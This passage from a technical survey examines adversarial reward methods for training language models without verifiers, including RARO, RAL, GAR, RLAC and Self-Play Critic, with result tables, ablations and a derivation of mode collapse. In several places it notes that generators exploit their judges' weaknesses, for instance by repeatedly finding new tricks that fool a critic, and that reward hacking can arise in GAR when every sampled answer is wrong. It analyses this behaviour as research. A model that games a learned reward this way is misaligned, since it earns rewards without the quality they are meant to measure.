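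All the models came from the Qwen2.5 family and had already been trained to follow instructions, but not to reason at length. The table gives the percentage of correct answers or, for poetry, the percentage of poems that GPT-5 preferred to the published one.

| Method | Countdown, 1.5B | DeepMath, 7B | Poetry, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.0 | 44.2 | 1.2 |
| SFT on the answers | 40.7 | 42.3 | 5.9 |
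| SFT on answers with self-written reasoning | 12.5 | 48.6 | 5.1 |
| Iterative DPO, best of three rounds | 40.4 | 36.9 | 5.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on the expert answer's likelihood | 2.2 | 49.3 | 3.9 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with a verifier | 57.7 | 66.2 | no verifier |

RARO beats every method that has the same data and no verifier. One of these methods, iterative DPO, trains the model to prefer the expert's answer to one the model has just written, which makes it nearly the same as SPIN. Its accuracy on Countdown fell from 40.4% in the first round to 32.5% and 32.2% in the next two. It penalises correct solutions that differ from the reference, as SPIN does with spreadsheet formulas, whereas RARO's critic can declare a tie.

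The likelihood method samples reasoning and rewards it according to how probable it makes the expert's answer. It optimizes RARO's original goal directly, without a judge. It was the best alternative on DeepMath, but on Countdown it hardly improved on the untrained model. Cai and colleagues suspect that the untrained model's probabilities carried too little information.

On Countdown, RARO scores 3.3 points below training with a verifier. On DeepMath, the gap is 7 to 10 points at the three model sizes tested, and RARO achieves 55% to 60% of the improvement that a verifier gives. The lay summary of *Escaping the Verifier* on the ICML website describes RARO as coming close to training with automatic checkers, which is fair for Countdown but less so for DeepMath.

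RARO's accuracy on Countdown depends on how many tokens the model may use for reasoning. It scored 33.1% with 256 tokens, which was below SFT, and 61.3% with 4,096. In the published solutions, the model tries combinations, notes whether a result is too high or too low, and tries again. Increasing the model size to 3 billion parameters lowered the score to 49.7%, but the score from training with a verifier also fell, to 53.5%, so the adversarial game probably didn't cause the drop.

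A RARO step takes moderately longer than a step of reinforcement learning with a verifier. It took 310 seconds compared with 270 on Countdown, and 330 compared with 250 on DeepMath. Both methods used 32 H100 chips to train the 7B models. RARO also needs more steps to reach the same accuracy on Countdown, because the critic must learn to judge answers before its judgments can help the policy improve.

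### What fails when a part is missing

Cai and colleagues removed one component at a time and retrained the 1.5B model on DeepMath. For comparison, the untrained model scores 29.6% and SFT 35.7%.

| Version | Accuracy | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Full RARO | 41.3 | |
| Without shared weights | 39.4 | None reported |
| Without the tie option | 38.6 | An unsure critic has to guess |
| Without pairwise comparison | 36.9 | The policy's reward varies widely |
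| Without critic reasoning | 35.9 | The critic ties on every pair |
| Without the replay buffer | 35.4 | The critic's reward swings, then it ties on every pair |

Each score has a standard error of about 1.9 points, and the table reports one run per version. The drops for shared weights and ties are therefore within the noise. The other three drops are larger, and each comes with a visible change in the training curves.

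The payoffs explain why a critic without reasoning always declares a tie. A small model that has to answer at once can rarely tell which of two mathematical results is correct. If its guesses are right less than 55% of the time, its best strategy is to declare a tie every time, and the policy stops learning. The policy then gets the same flat reward as a generator under discriminator dominance, although here the critic is too weak instead of too strong.

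When the critic was given one answer at a time, the policy's reward became much noisier. Cai and colleagues believe that the expert's answer serves as a reference point. Without it, the critic applies its own standard for what counts as an expert's answer, and that standard can shift from one sample to the next.

The run without replay is the clearest case of cycling among the newer methods. After about 300 steps, the critic's reward began to swing severely. The swings ended in constant ties, from which neither the policy nor the critic could recover. Cai and colleagues believe the policy was cycling through a fixed set of tricks. The evidence is indirect, consisting of the swings and their absence when the critic also trains on old answers. Nobody ran the late critic on stored answers to see which tricks it could no longer detect.

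The accuracies understate these failures because the reported score for every version comes from the checkpoint with the best validation result. A run that collapsed late gets the score it had before the collapse.

### Whether the critic replaces a verifier

On Countdown, a critic that can do arithmetic can act as a verifier without needing the expert's answer. In the published example, the critic evaluates (45−23)+(20/10) and gets 24, then evaluates the other expression and gets 87. It is also prompted to decide which answer is correct rather than which one an expert wrote. Countdown therefore shows that the game can turn a skill the model already has into a reward, on a task where checking an answer is much easier than finding one.

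Checking a DeepMath answer usually means solving the problem, but one of the two answers the critic compares is always the expert's, and the expert is nearly always right. If the two answers agree, the critic can mark the policy's as correct without doing any mathematics. This step is answer matching, the same check that a verifier makes.

When the answers differ, the policy's is wrong, but the critic doesn't know which one that is. What a wrong answer earns depends on what the critic does next:

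| Critic's behaviour when the answers differ | Average reward for a wrong answer | Reward for a matching answer |
|---|---|---|
| Always names the expert's | 0 | 0.6 |
| Names the expert's 75% of the time | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| Guesses | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Ties | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Correct answers receive a higher reward in every row except the last. Even a critic that can only spot agreement, and otherwise guesses, weakly favors correct answers. The critic's mathematical ability makes the reward less noisy and prevents ties, but much of the useful signal comes from the comparison with a known answer.

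The critic seems to have judged many wrong answers to be tied with the expert's. Cai and colleagues report that, after about 150 steps, ties made up around 70% of its verdicts. The final 1.5B model answered 41% of test problems correctly. Unless it did much better on the training problems, at least 29% of comparisons must have been ties on a wrong answer, which is about half of all the wrong answers. These received the same reward as correct answers, which may account for much of the gap between RARO and training with a verifier.

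The model also learns from the correct answers in a second way. On DeepMath the critic is rewarded for identifying the correct one of two results, so the shared model is trained on multiple-choice mathematics with verified answers, much like critics rewarded against known correct answers. The version with separate weights lost only 1.9 points, so this training probably accounts for a small part of the gain. Cai and colleagues also used the verifier to pick the best checkpoint, which wouldn't be possible on a task whose answers can't be checked.

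The best evidence that the critic learned to judge answers comes from using it after training. The policy writes 16 answers to a problem, and the critic compares them two at a time in a knockout tournament, with four votes per match. No expert answer is present, so a critic that could only match answers to a key would choose at random and gain nothing. With the 7B model, the winner was correct on 68.4% of DeepMath problems, compared with 57.8% for a single answer. On Countdown, the tournament raised accuracy from 54.4% to 75.0%.

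### A judge that sees one answer and doesn't reason

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method, Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), that makes the opposite choices and still works on some tasks. A separate judge reads a single answer and outputs one token, A for reference or B for generated. The probability of A is the generator's reward. The judge isn't given the reference answer alongside the one it scores, so it can't simply check whether the two match. To prevent discriminator dominance, RAL skips most of the judge's updates while the judge's accuracy is above 75% or 90%, depending on the task.

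Bou and colleagues tested RAL on four-digit multiplication, on Countdown puzzles written as code, and on working out a molecule's chemical formula from SMILES, a notation for writing its structure as a line of text. The reference answers were computed products for multiplication, GPT-5.5 solutions checked by a program for Countdown, and formulas from a chemistry dataset for the SMILES task. The table gives scores out of 100 on held-out questions.

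| Task and generator | SFT | RAL, judge as large as the generator | RAL, larger judge | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication, 0.6B | 0.5 | 86.1 | 94.9 (4B) | 93.8 |
| Countdown in code, 1.7B | 44.9 | 71.8 | 87.8 (32B) | 85.8 |
| Chemical formulas, 8B | 94.5 | 77.3 | 81.6 (32B) | 67.9 |

On Countdown, a judge the size of the generator performs much worse than a verifier, while a 32B judge, nearly 20 times as large, matches it. The 32B judge's 2-point lead is not significant, and Bou and colleagues trained for more steps with RAL than with the verifier. RARO's critic was no larger than its policy but came closer to the verifier's performance on a similar puzzle. Reasoning may make up for size, though the models and exact tasks differ. On chemical formulas, plain SFT did much better than training with either the judge or the verifier.

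The title's phrase "reference samples alone" is a slight overstatement, because the judge's prompts also include information about the tasks. The multiplication prompt describes the reference answers as exact products, and the Countdown prompt lists the puzzle's rules. A large judge also adds knowledge that the generator lacks, as GPT-5.2-chat did in ROPD.

A discriminator may not learn to recognize correctness at all when it is harder to see. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a discriminator on bug fixes written by people. When its score was the only reward, the model learned to make small, human-looking edits but fixed no more bugs than before.

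### Poetry and the remaining oscillation

Poetry is the stronger test of learning without a verifier, because no two poems match, there is no way to calculate which is better, and the reference poems were written by people. RARO's win rate against the published poems grew with model size, from 7.8% at 1.5B to 17.2% at 3B and 25.0% at 7B, while no other method exceeded 7%. GPT-5 also scored the poems one at a time. At 7B, the average score was 54.0 out of 100 before training, 65.4 with SFT and 77.3 with RARO.

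These are large gains, but GPT-5 is the only judge, with no human raters, and it still preferred the published poem three times out of four. GPT-5 also wrote the prompts, which describe each published poem's theme and form, so a model can win partly by following the prompt closely.

The tournament worked well on mathematics but did little for poetry. Picking the critic's favourite of 16 poems left the 7B model's win rate at 25.0% and raised the average score by only 2 points. Either the 16 poems were too alike for the choice to matter, or the final critic's preferences had little to do with GPT-5's. The published example of a poetry critique makes the second explanation plausible, because the critic gives little reason to prefer either poem. It praises one for its "static and inventive feeling" and describes the other as "an abstractus timeframe-filled poem".

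Such a critic could have trained the policy to write better poems because the critic changed throughout training, and the policy had to satisfy each version in turn. A critic that penalises clichés at one stage and vague endings at another could improve the poems overall, even if its last version favours a narrow range of poems. Cai and colleagues mention that the critic may prefer very different answers at different stages.

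The critic's changing preferences also show up as instability. In the 7B poetry run, the policy's and critic's rewards oscillated throughout, even with RARO's replay buffer. The validation score also swung, though it rose overall. Cai and colleagues compare this to image GANs, whose discriminators can overfit to temporary quirks of the generator. They leave open whether the swings are harmful or simply reflect that a prompt has many good poems. The reported scores come from the best checkpoint, so they don't show how much worse the model would be if training stopped at a low point.

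The critic's payoffs may be partly responsible. For poetry, Cai and colleagues lowered its reward for declaring a tie to 0.5. Guessing which poem is the expert's earns at least 0.5 on average, so the critic never gains by declaring a tie, and it gains by choosing a poem whenever it has even slight evidence. The policy then gets rewards of 0 or 1 based on weak evidence, which the tie option was meant to prevent. No published run uses a tie reward of 0.55 for poetry.

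Bou and colleagues observed similar swings, and one of their measurements helps to explain them. In their largest experiment, they trained a 32B model to write abstracts for grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health from the title alone, with applicants' own abstracts as references. The 235B judge trained partly on stored abstracts from earlier in the run, and a slowly updated copy of it gave the rewards. When people who had a biomedical PhD or were studying for one compared a real abstract with a generated one, they mistook the generated one for the real one 55% of the time, up from 44% before training.

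The judge's accuracy on new abstracts repeatedly fell and recovered during training, but its accuracy on the stored ones stayed high. So the generator kept finding new tricks, each of which worked until the judge learned to detect it, rather than returning to ones the judge had forgotten. Replay cannot prevent these swings, because the buffer holds only tricks that the generator has already used. The same may have happened in RARO's poetry run, and separate accuracy curves for old and new poems would show whether it did.

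## Judges trained jointly but checked against outside evidence

In RARO's poetry run, the critic learned only from the contest, and the rewards never settled. On other tasks, a judge can also learn from evidence that neither model controls, such as a known answer, an encyclopedia or the result of running a program. That should stop it from relying on a habit that distinguishes two authors but is unrelated to quality. APO used human comparisons as this evidence, but collected them only once, before training. The newer methods collect fresh evidence on every batch of answers. This makes their results harder to interpret, because rewarding correct answers improves a model even without a judge.

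### Scoring reasoning in slices

*Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) trained a discriminator to score a solution piece by piece. Its method, GAR, cuts the generator's reasoning at line breaks and at words such as "Wait" and "Therefore", then merges neighbouring pieces until a new line of thought begins or the slice reaches 320 tokens. The discriminator briefly analyses each slice and answers yes if it is sound and no if it isn't. The slice score $R^s$ is the share of slices that get a yes.

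The generator's reward is $R^m+R^s$, where $R^m$ is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and $R^s$ is the fraction of the solution's slices that the discriminator approves. Because $R^s$ never exceeds 1, a wrong answer cannot earn more than a correct one. A correct solution with 3 of 10 slices approved earns 1.3, and a wrong one with 8 approved earns 0.8. The discriminator has the most influence when the sampled answers to a question are all wrong or all right, because $R^m$ is then the same for every answer and GRPO can only compare them by $R^s$. Reward hacking could also occur in these groups, since when every answer is wrong, GRPO reinforces whichever solution the discriminator scores highest.

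The discriminator has two rewards of its own:

$$R^{\text{dis}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[\log D]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{gen}}[\log(1-D)]+\tfrac12 R^a$$

The first two terms are the original GAN objective, applied to equal numbers of reference and generated slices. The third, the alignment reward $R^a$, is the rate at which verdicts on slices agree with the correctness of the final answer. Suppose a ten-slice solution fails only because of an error in its last slice. A judge that approves the nine sound slices and rejects the faulty one gets an alignment reward of 0.1, while a judge that rejects all ten gets 1. Labels based on the final answer probably also hurt R-AIRL's dense judge, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such labels are noisy.

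The two rewards conflict when the generator writes a sound slice in a correct solution. The GAN terms reward rejecting the slice because the generator wrote it, while the alignment reward favours approving it. Once generated slices match the reference slices, only the alignment reward still separates good solutions from bad ones.

DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reference reasoning, and the generators were smaller models already distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so the discriminator compares a student model's reasoning with its teacher's. Before joint training, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the discriminator on yes-or-no labels from OpenAI's o4-mini. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on seven mathematics tests.

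| Generator | AIME24 | AIME25 | MATH500 | GSM8K | AMC23 | OlympiadBench | LiveMathBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, before | 54.0 | 38.0 | 94.3 | 90.6 | 90.3 | 52.5 | 18.4 |
| Qwen 7B, GAR | 61.3 | 44.3 | 94.8 | 92.2 | 92.5 | 54.8 | 24.9 |
| Llama 8B, before | 43.7 | 30.3 | 88.1 | 82.9 | 84.5 | 48.2 | 18.5 |
| Llama 8B, GAR | 53.7 | 36.2 | 91.3 | 85.2 | 90.0 | 50.9 | 22.4 |

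Each figure averages three training runs with ten samples per problem, more repetition than for most of the newer methods. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the 7.3-point gain for the Qwen model amounts to about two more problems solved. The gains are measured against the model before training. The ablations, which add one part at a time to the Qwen model, show how much of the gain comes from the discriminator.

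| Version | AIME24 | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.0 | 38.0 |
| Answer check only | 56.3 | 40.7 |
| Answer check and an off-the-shelf critic | 56.7 | 40.4 |
| Answer check and GAR's fine-tuned discriminator, frozen | 58.6 | 42.0 |
| The same discriminator, updated with the alignment reward | 59.4 | 42.8 |
| The same discriminator, updated with the GAN reward | 60.2 | 43.3 |
| Full GAR | 61.3 | 44.3 |

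The GAN reward adds 1.3 to 1.9 points, depending on the test and on whether the alignment reward is also used. The alignment reward adds 0.8 to 1.1. The GAN reward therefore accounts for about a quarter of the total gain, or roughly half a problem on each test. Surprisingly, telling authors apart helped the discriminator more than learning which answers were correct. Authorship labels are at least never wrong, unlike the alignment labels. But the GAN reward also brings in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, which the version with only an answer check never uses. Liu and colleagues don't compare GAR with SFT on the same reasoning, so some of the gain may be ordinary distillation.

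The length of a slice matters more than either reward. AIME24 accuracy fell to 57.4% at 160 tokens and to 56.5% at 1,120 tokens. Liu and colleagues explain that short slices rarely contain an error and very long ones nearly always do, so in both cases the discriminator gives most slices the same label and the training signal fades. Training took only 19 hours when the discriminator stopped after 128 tokens, compared with 16 hours for the answer check alone. Without that cap, it took 43 hours and did no better.

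In another run, Liu and colleagues dropped the answer check. The generator stopped after three slices, before reaching an answer, and trained only on the discriminator's scores. After 6 hours, the generator scored 57.7% on AIME24, slightly better than with the answer check alone but 3.6 points below the full method. An alignment reward needs a final answer, so the only guidance left was probably o4-mini's earlier labels and DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

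Liu and colleagues also tested whether the adversarial term could change the generator's style, regardless of correctness. The discriminator learned to tell Google's Gemini from DeepSeek-R1, and the generator then trained against it. Ten students could tell the generator's slices from Gemini's 82% of the time before this training and 56% of the time after it. Liu and colleagues don't report whether imitating Gemini helped the generator solve more problems.

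In one of their published verdicts, the discriminator approves a slice that finds a minimum of 15, and its explanation cites the expression $\sqrt{x^2+144}+\sqrt{(15-x)^2+81}$. That expression is always at least 21, because the first root is at least 12 and the second at least 9. This error is a reason to be wary of the judge's explanations. The explanation comes after the verdict and doesn't affect the reward, but it suggests that the check behind the verdict can be shallow.

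### A critic that has to name the mistake

GAR's discriminator can reject a slice without being right about what is wrong with it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, required the critic to name one specific fault, which an external validator then checks. RLAC stands for reinforcement learning with adversarial critic. An eight-sentence biography contains about 30 checkable facts, and a program has endless possible inputs, so checking everything is expensive or impossible. But an answer meets every criterion exactly when it meets the one it is most likely to fail. If $R(a,c)$ is 1 when answer $a$ meets criterion $c$ and 0 otherwise, the goal is

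$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[\min_c R(a,c)\Big].$$

The critic is trained to find that minimum. If the generator's output fails the criterion the critic selects, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0. If the output meets the criterion, the rewards are reversed.

One published example is a biography of the Islamic scholar Amina Wadud. Its sixth sentence calls her the first woman to lead a Friday prayer in a major American mosque. Before training, the critic objected to the first sentence, which calls her a prominent scholar based in the United States, and gave no reason beyond denying it. After training, it picked the sixth sentence and explained that the prayer took place in a church hall in New York. The validator first confirms that the sentence makes the disputed claim. Without this step, a critic could win by citing an error the biography doesn't contain. FactScore,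 an existing fact-checking tool, then compares the claim with Wikipedia, and the critic wins if the claim is false.

The human-written Wikipedia articles serve only as evidence. The critic never sees a reference answer, so it isn't a discriminator and can't win by recognising who wrote a text.

In each round, the generator writes ten biographies for each of 120 people, and the critic makes four accusations against each biography. DPO then trains the generator to prefer biographies that survived over those that didn't, and the critic to prefer accusations that the validator upheld. The table gives results for biographies of 50 other people. FactTune-FS checks every fact before running DPO, and ArmoRM is a fixed reward model. FactScore is the proportion of stated facts that are correct.

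| Model and method | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | FactScore | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before | 19.6 | 12.1 | 0.619 | |
| Qwen3-4B, ArmoRM | 21.0 | 10.0 | 0.677 | |
| Qwen3-4B, FactTune-FS | 20.7 | 6.0 | 0.775 | 341,657 |
| Qwen3-4B, RLAC | 21.6 | 4.8 | 0.817 | 48,000 |
| Qwen3-8B, before | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | |
| Qwen3-8B, ArmoRM | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | |
| Qwen3-8B, FactTune-FS | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
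| Qwen3-8B, RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

RLAC's main advantage is that it needs fewer checks. With four accusations per biography, 1,200 biographies require 4,800 checks a round, while checking every fact would require about 36,000. This comparison excludes the compute needed to run and train the critic, which is as large as the generator. On answers to medical questions, RLAC again scored slightly higher than FactTune-FS (0.955 against 0.945), with about a seventh of the checks.

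RLAC's advantage in accuracy is smaller but seems real. Over three random seeds with the 4B model, RLAC averaged 0.831 and FactTune-FS 0.793, with standard deviations below 0.02. The gain came from stating fewer false facts rather than more true ones. FactScore is both the validator and the final test, so if the generator had learned to write false claims that FactScore accepts, these results would not show it.

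### Freezing RLAC's critic

Wu and colleagues repeated the 4B experiment with a critic that never trains, and with a validator that gives random verdicts.

| Version | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 12.1 | 0.619 |
| Random verdicts | 19.8 | 12.8 | 0.607 |
| Frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 0.825 |
| Trained critic | 21.6 | 4.8 | 0.817 |

The contest achieved nothing without truthful verdicts. When verdicts were truthful, the frozen critic did slightly better than the trained one on FactScore, the main measure. Wu and colleagues call this result superficial, because the generator raised its score partly by saying less. The objection is fair, since the generator lost almost two correct facts per biography, but it also applies to RLAC's own reward. Accusations concern only what a biography says, so a vague biography is safe from them. The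 instruction to write eight sentences doesn't prevent this, because it limits only the length.

The critic's accusations provide better evidence for training it. Before long, about 81% of the facts that the frozen critic named as false were actually true. By then around 82% of all the facts in the biographies were true, so it did little better than picking facts at random. About 60% of the facts that the trained critic named were true, so it found errors at roughly twice the rate of random picks. The comparison is approximate, because an accusation also fails if the biography never made the claim.

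In programming, the critic writes a test input, and the validator runs it on the generator's program and on a reference solution. Any difference in output counts as a failure. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct wrote the reference solutions, and Wu and colleagues kept only those that passed the dataset's existing tests. A mistake those tests missed would penalise a correct program. In one published example, the program should enlarge a drawing while keeping its contents, but it erases them. The untrained critic misses this bug because it tests an empty canvas, while the trained critic exposes it by testing a filled one.

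RLAC raised the Instruct model's average over nine benchmark scores from 55.1 to 56.6, compared with 55.9 for AceCoder-Rule, which rewards programs for passing the dataset's tests. RLAC ran 192,000 tests, 97.5% fewer than AceCoder-Rule's total of about 7.86 million. But RLAC also trained on 2,000 problems instead of about 22,000, so AceCoder-Rule ran less than four times as many tests per problem. Wu and colleagues also point out that the tests take little compute to run.

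The frozen critic's tests exposed real errors 42% of the time at first and 34% after three rounds, while the trained critic stayed above 39%. On the HumanEval programming benchmark, the generator reached 92.1% with the frozen critic and 93.3% with the trained one, a difference of two problems out of 164. But full RLAC also scored 92.1% when GPT-4o wrote the reference solutions, so the choice of reference solutions changed the score as much as training the critic did.

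### Errors planted for a critic to find

Self-Play Critic (*SPC*; Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses its generator only to train the judge, called the critic. The "sneaky" generator never learns to solve problems. It takes a correct step in a mathematical solution and rewrites it with an error. If the critic accepts the faulty step, the generator gets a reward of 1 and the critic gets −1, and the rewards are reversed if the critic rejects it.

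The method has to establish that the rewritten step is wrong. A separate model, the solver, completes the solution several times from the original step and several times from the rewritten one. A pair enters the game only if the solver reaches the right answer at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the rewritten one. As in GAR, the evidence is a set of known final answers, but here a controlled comparison connects them to a single step. That makes the labels much cleaner than GAR's alignment reward, though not perfect. If a valid but awkward rewrite cuts the solver's success rate to 30%, four attempts will all fail 24% of the time, and the step would count as wrong. Errors that the solver repairs never enter the game.

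Training the sneaky generator with the solver's verdict raised the share of its steps that derailed the solver from 21.5% to 34%, while training without the verdict lowered the share to 12%. The verdict matters because a generator rewarded only for getting steps past the critic can succeed by writing harmless ones.

The critic started from Qwen2.5-7B. Before the game, both models were trained on examples built from PRM800K, a dataset in which people had marked steps as right or wrong. Chen, Zhang and colleagues say the method needs no human labels for individual steps, but this is true only of the game. The table shows the critic's average accuracy on correct and incorrect steps, where guessing gives 50%.

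| Critic | ProcessBench | PRM800K | DeltaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, prompted | 75.2 | 71.4 | 50.9 |
| SPC before the game | 70.8 | 71.0 | 54.9 |
| SPC after one round | 76.8 | 72.8 | 58.8 |
| SPC after two rounds | 77.7 | 75.8 | 60.5 |

The second round at first made the critic worse. By then the sneaky generator fooled the newest critic in only 13% of games, and training on those games lowered the critic's ProcessBench accuracy from 76.8% to 72.0%. Chen, Zhang and colleagues suspect overfitting. They went back to the initial critic, which the generator could fool in 32.5% of games, and retrained it on the data from both rounds to produce the critic in the last row. Unlike discriminator dominance in text GANs, this imbalance harmed the judge itself. It did so even though the labels were correct, because the games had become too easy.

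A solver can also use the critic's verdicts, rewriting any rejected step up to five times. On MATH500 this raised Llama 3.1 8B from 47.0% to 54.5% and Qwen2.5-32B from 78.0% to 83.0%. A majority vote over five solutions did about as well, at 55.6% and 82.0%, and combining the two methods reached 62.8% and 85.2%. Nobody trained a solver against these verdicts, so the results don't show whether the critic would fail as a training reward, as some of R-AIRL's judges did.

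### How much correctness evidence achieves alone

For each method, one of the published comparisons comes close to using the outside evidence without the contest.

| Method and test | Total gain | Gain without the contest | What the comparison used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAR, AIME24 | 7.3 | 2.3 | Reinforcement learning with an answer check |
| GAR, AIME25 | 6.3 | 2.7 | The same |
| RLAC, biographies, 4B | 0.198 | 0.156 | DPO after checking every fact |
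| RLAC, biographies, 8B | 0.236 | 0.214 | The same |
| RLAC, programming, Instruct model | 1.5 | 0.8 | Existing tests, on 11 times as many problems |
| SPC, ProcessBench | 6.9 | 6.0 | Errors from a generator not yet trained against the critic |

Outside evidence alone accounts for about 80% to 90% of the gain on RLAC's biographies and for SPC's critic. SPC's figure is the share of the gain reached in the first round, when all the planted errors came from a generator trained only with SFT. On SPC's other two tests, the first round accounted for less of the gain, 38% on PRM800K and 70% on DeltaBench. The second round also added more data, so the contest between generator and critic doesn't explain all of the remaining gain.

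The judge could account for more of the gain in GAR than in the other systems, since the answer check alone produces only a third to two-fifths of it. But a frozen discriminator, fine-tuned on o4-mini's labels, adds another 1.3 to 2.3 points. Updating the discriminator adds a further 2.3 to 2.7 points, and only this part depends on joint training.

### Kimi K2 and evidence from other tasks

Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, used a judge that is updated during training at a much larger scale, in a model with over a trillion parameters. According to Kimi's announcement, the model acts as its own critic on tasks without a checkable answer, such as writing a research report. A third-party summary, *Kimi K2*, says the critic is first trained with SFT on preference data, then compares pairs of the policy's answers using written criteria, some of them from human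 annotators. During reinforcement learning, the policy also answers questions with checkable results, which are used to keep refining the critic.

The critic and the policy cooperate, because better judgments help the policy and the policy's checked answers help the critic. The critic doesn't gain when the policy fails, and it isn't trained to tell the policy's answers from reference text. The two therefore have no opposing objectives that could make training cycle, though the policy can still exploit the critic's mistakes. K2's benchmark scores measure the finished model, so they can't show how much updating the critic contributed.

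*No More Stale Feedback* (2026) trains a cooperative critic alongside the agent it advises, where an agent is a model that acts in an environment over many steps. The prompt instructs the critic to base its advice strictly on the task's official score and to make at most two suggestions. According to the paper, this constraint stabilises training. *Reward Engine* (2026) avoids joint training. It tests a reward against counterexamples, repairs it, checks that each repair still handles the earlier cases, and then freezes the reward while it is in use. Because the reward is frozen, it can't adapt to exploits that weren't tested beforehand.

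Grounding is harder for K2's critic, because it is updated on evidence from mathematics and programming but also judges creative writing and other matters of taste. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a set of notes on the model, describes the updates as grounding subjective judgments in objective performance. That depends on whether a critic that gets better at spotting wrong proofs also gets better at spotting dull prose. R-AIRL's judges did transfer from clinical questions to arithmetic, but both kinds of question have right answers. A direct test would compare how often the updated critic and a frozen copy agree with human readers about new pieces of writing.

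## Does the model's output lose variety?

A prompt for a poem or an essay has many good answers, but a model that wrote the same good one every time could still win every comparison of single answers. Most benchmarks don't measure variety either, so scores can rise while variety falls. Suppose one model has a 50% chance of solving each problem in a test, and another always solves the same 60% of the problems and never the rest. With one attempt per problem, the second model scores higher, 60% to 50%. With two attempts, the first model reaches 75% and the second stays at 60%.

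### Why an ideal judge can favour a narrow model

Mode collapse doesn't require a faulty judge. Suppose an ideal discriminator learns afresh after every update, so that its score for an answer is always $s(y)=\log\big(p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)/p_\theta(y\mid x)\big)$. The REINFORCE rule multiplies each sampled answer's gradient by this score, and the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[s(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=-\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{data}}\big].$$

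Differentiating the KL divergence confirms this. The derivative is minus the left-hand side plus the average of $\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta$, and that average is zero because probabilities sum to 1. Training the generator against an ideal, continually updated discriminator therefore reduces the KL divergence from the generator to the reference text.

SFT minimises the opposite divergence, $\mathrm{KL}[p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_\theta]$. According to Sun and van der Schaar's comparison, SFT's divergence mainly penalises the model for leaving out kinds of answers the author uses, while the adversarial divergence mainly penalises it for writing answers the author wouldn't.

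Suppose an author explains a theorem with a proof as often as with a worked example, and muddles the two in 1% of answers. Suppose also that a small model can't learn both styles without confusing them, and must become one of the two models in the table.

| | Proof | Worked example | Muddle | Divergence under SFT | Divergence under adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference author | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | 0 | 0 |
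| Narrow model | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| Broad model | 35% | 35% | 30% | 0.31 | 0.78 |

SFT favours the broad model, although nearly a third of its answers are muddled, while adversarial training favours the narrow one, which almost never produces the worked example.

An exact match is still the ideal endpoint because, as the first row shows, both divergences are zero there and positive everywhere else. The theorems for SPIN and SPACE have the same endpoint. This target doesn't require less variety, and the two kinds of training lead to different results only when the model can't reach it.

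A generator that has nearly dropped an answer also has trouble recovering it. Suppose the reference author gives answer B 40% of the time and the model gives it 0.1% of the time. An ideal discriminator scores B at $\log 400\approx 6$, but the generator can learn from that score only if it samples B, and a group of eight samples contains B less than 1% of the time. With SFT, the model would train on B in 40% of similar cases, however rarely it generates B itself.

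This argument fits GAD best, because GAD trains its generator by reinforcement learning on a discriminator's score. RARO's derivation uses both directions of the divergence. It chooses the reward that makes the expert's answers most likely, and making those answers likely is also SFT's goal. But Cai and colleagues show in their proof that the policy then minimises the divergence from itself to the best policy for that reward. A policy that can't represent the best one may therefore drop parts of it.

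SPIN and SPACE avoid the problem in the generator's step. In the derivation in *SPACE*, the opponent also minimises the divergence from itself to the newly trained model. But both are the same network, so copying the weights brings the divergence to zero without forcing the opponent to drop any answers. On average, the first update of each round points in the same direction as an SFT update. Later updates lower the probability of the model's own previous answers, and the calculation doesn't show how that affects variety. Overshooting at a small $\lambda$ could reduce it, as in the earlier example where one of two answers almost vanished.

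### What a frozen discriminator does to two answers

Freezing the discriminator makes the loss of variety much worse. Suppose the reference author gives answer A 60% of the time and B 40%, and the model gives each half the time while the discriminator learns to score them. The ideal scores are $\log(0.6/0.5)\approx 0.18$ for A and $\log(0.4/0.5)\approx -0.22$ for B. Now freeze the discriminator and let $\pi$ be the model's probability of giving A. The average reward is

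$$0.18\,\pi-0.22\,(1-\pi),$$

which keeps rising until $\pi=1$. Without a KL penalty, full optimisation therefore puts all the probability on A, although the author gives B in two answers out of five.

An updated discriminator would reverse the shift towards A before that. If the model overshot to 70% A, the new scores would be −0.15 for A and 0.29 for B, so the reward would favour B. At 60% A, both scores are zero.

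A strong enough KL penalty also prevents the collapse. With $\beta=1$, the frozen discriminator leads to exactly 60% A, as the closed form in the first section implies. With $\beta=0.1$, it leads to 98.3%. With $\beta=0.001$, the coefficient in both GAD and RARO, the odds of A against B would be about $10^{176}$ to 1. Real training stops long before that, but the penalty is then so weak that it does almost nothing to preserve B, so preserving B depends on updating the judge. When Ye and colleagues froze GAD's discriminator, they noticed that the student's answers grew very long, but they don't report whether the answers also became more alike.

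### GAD's experiment with a mixture

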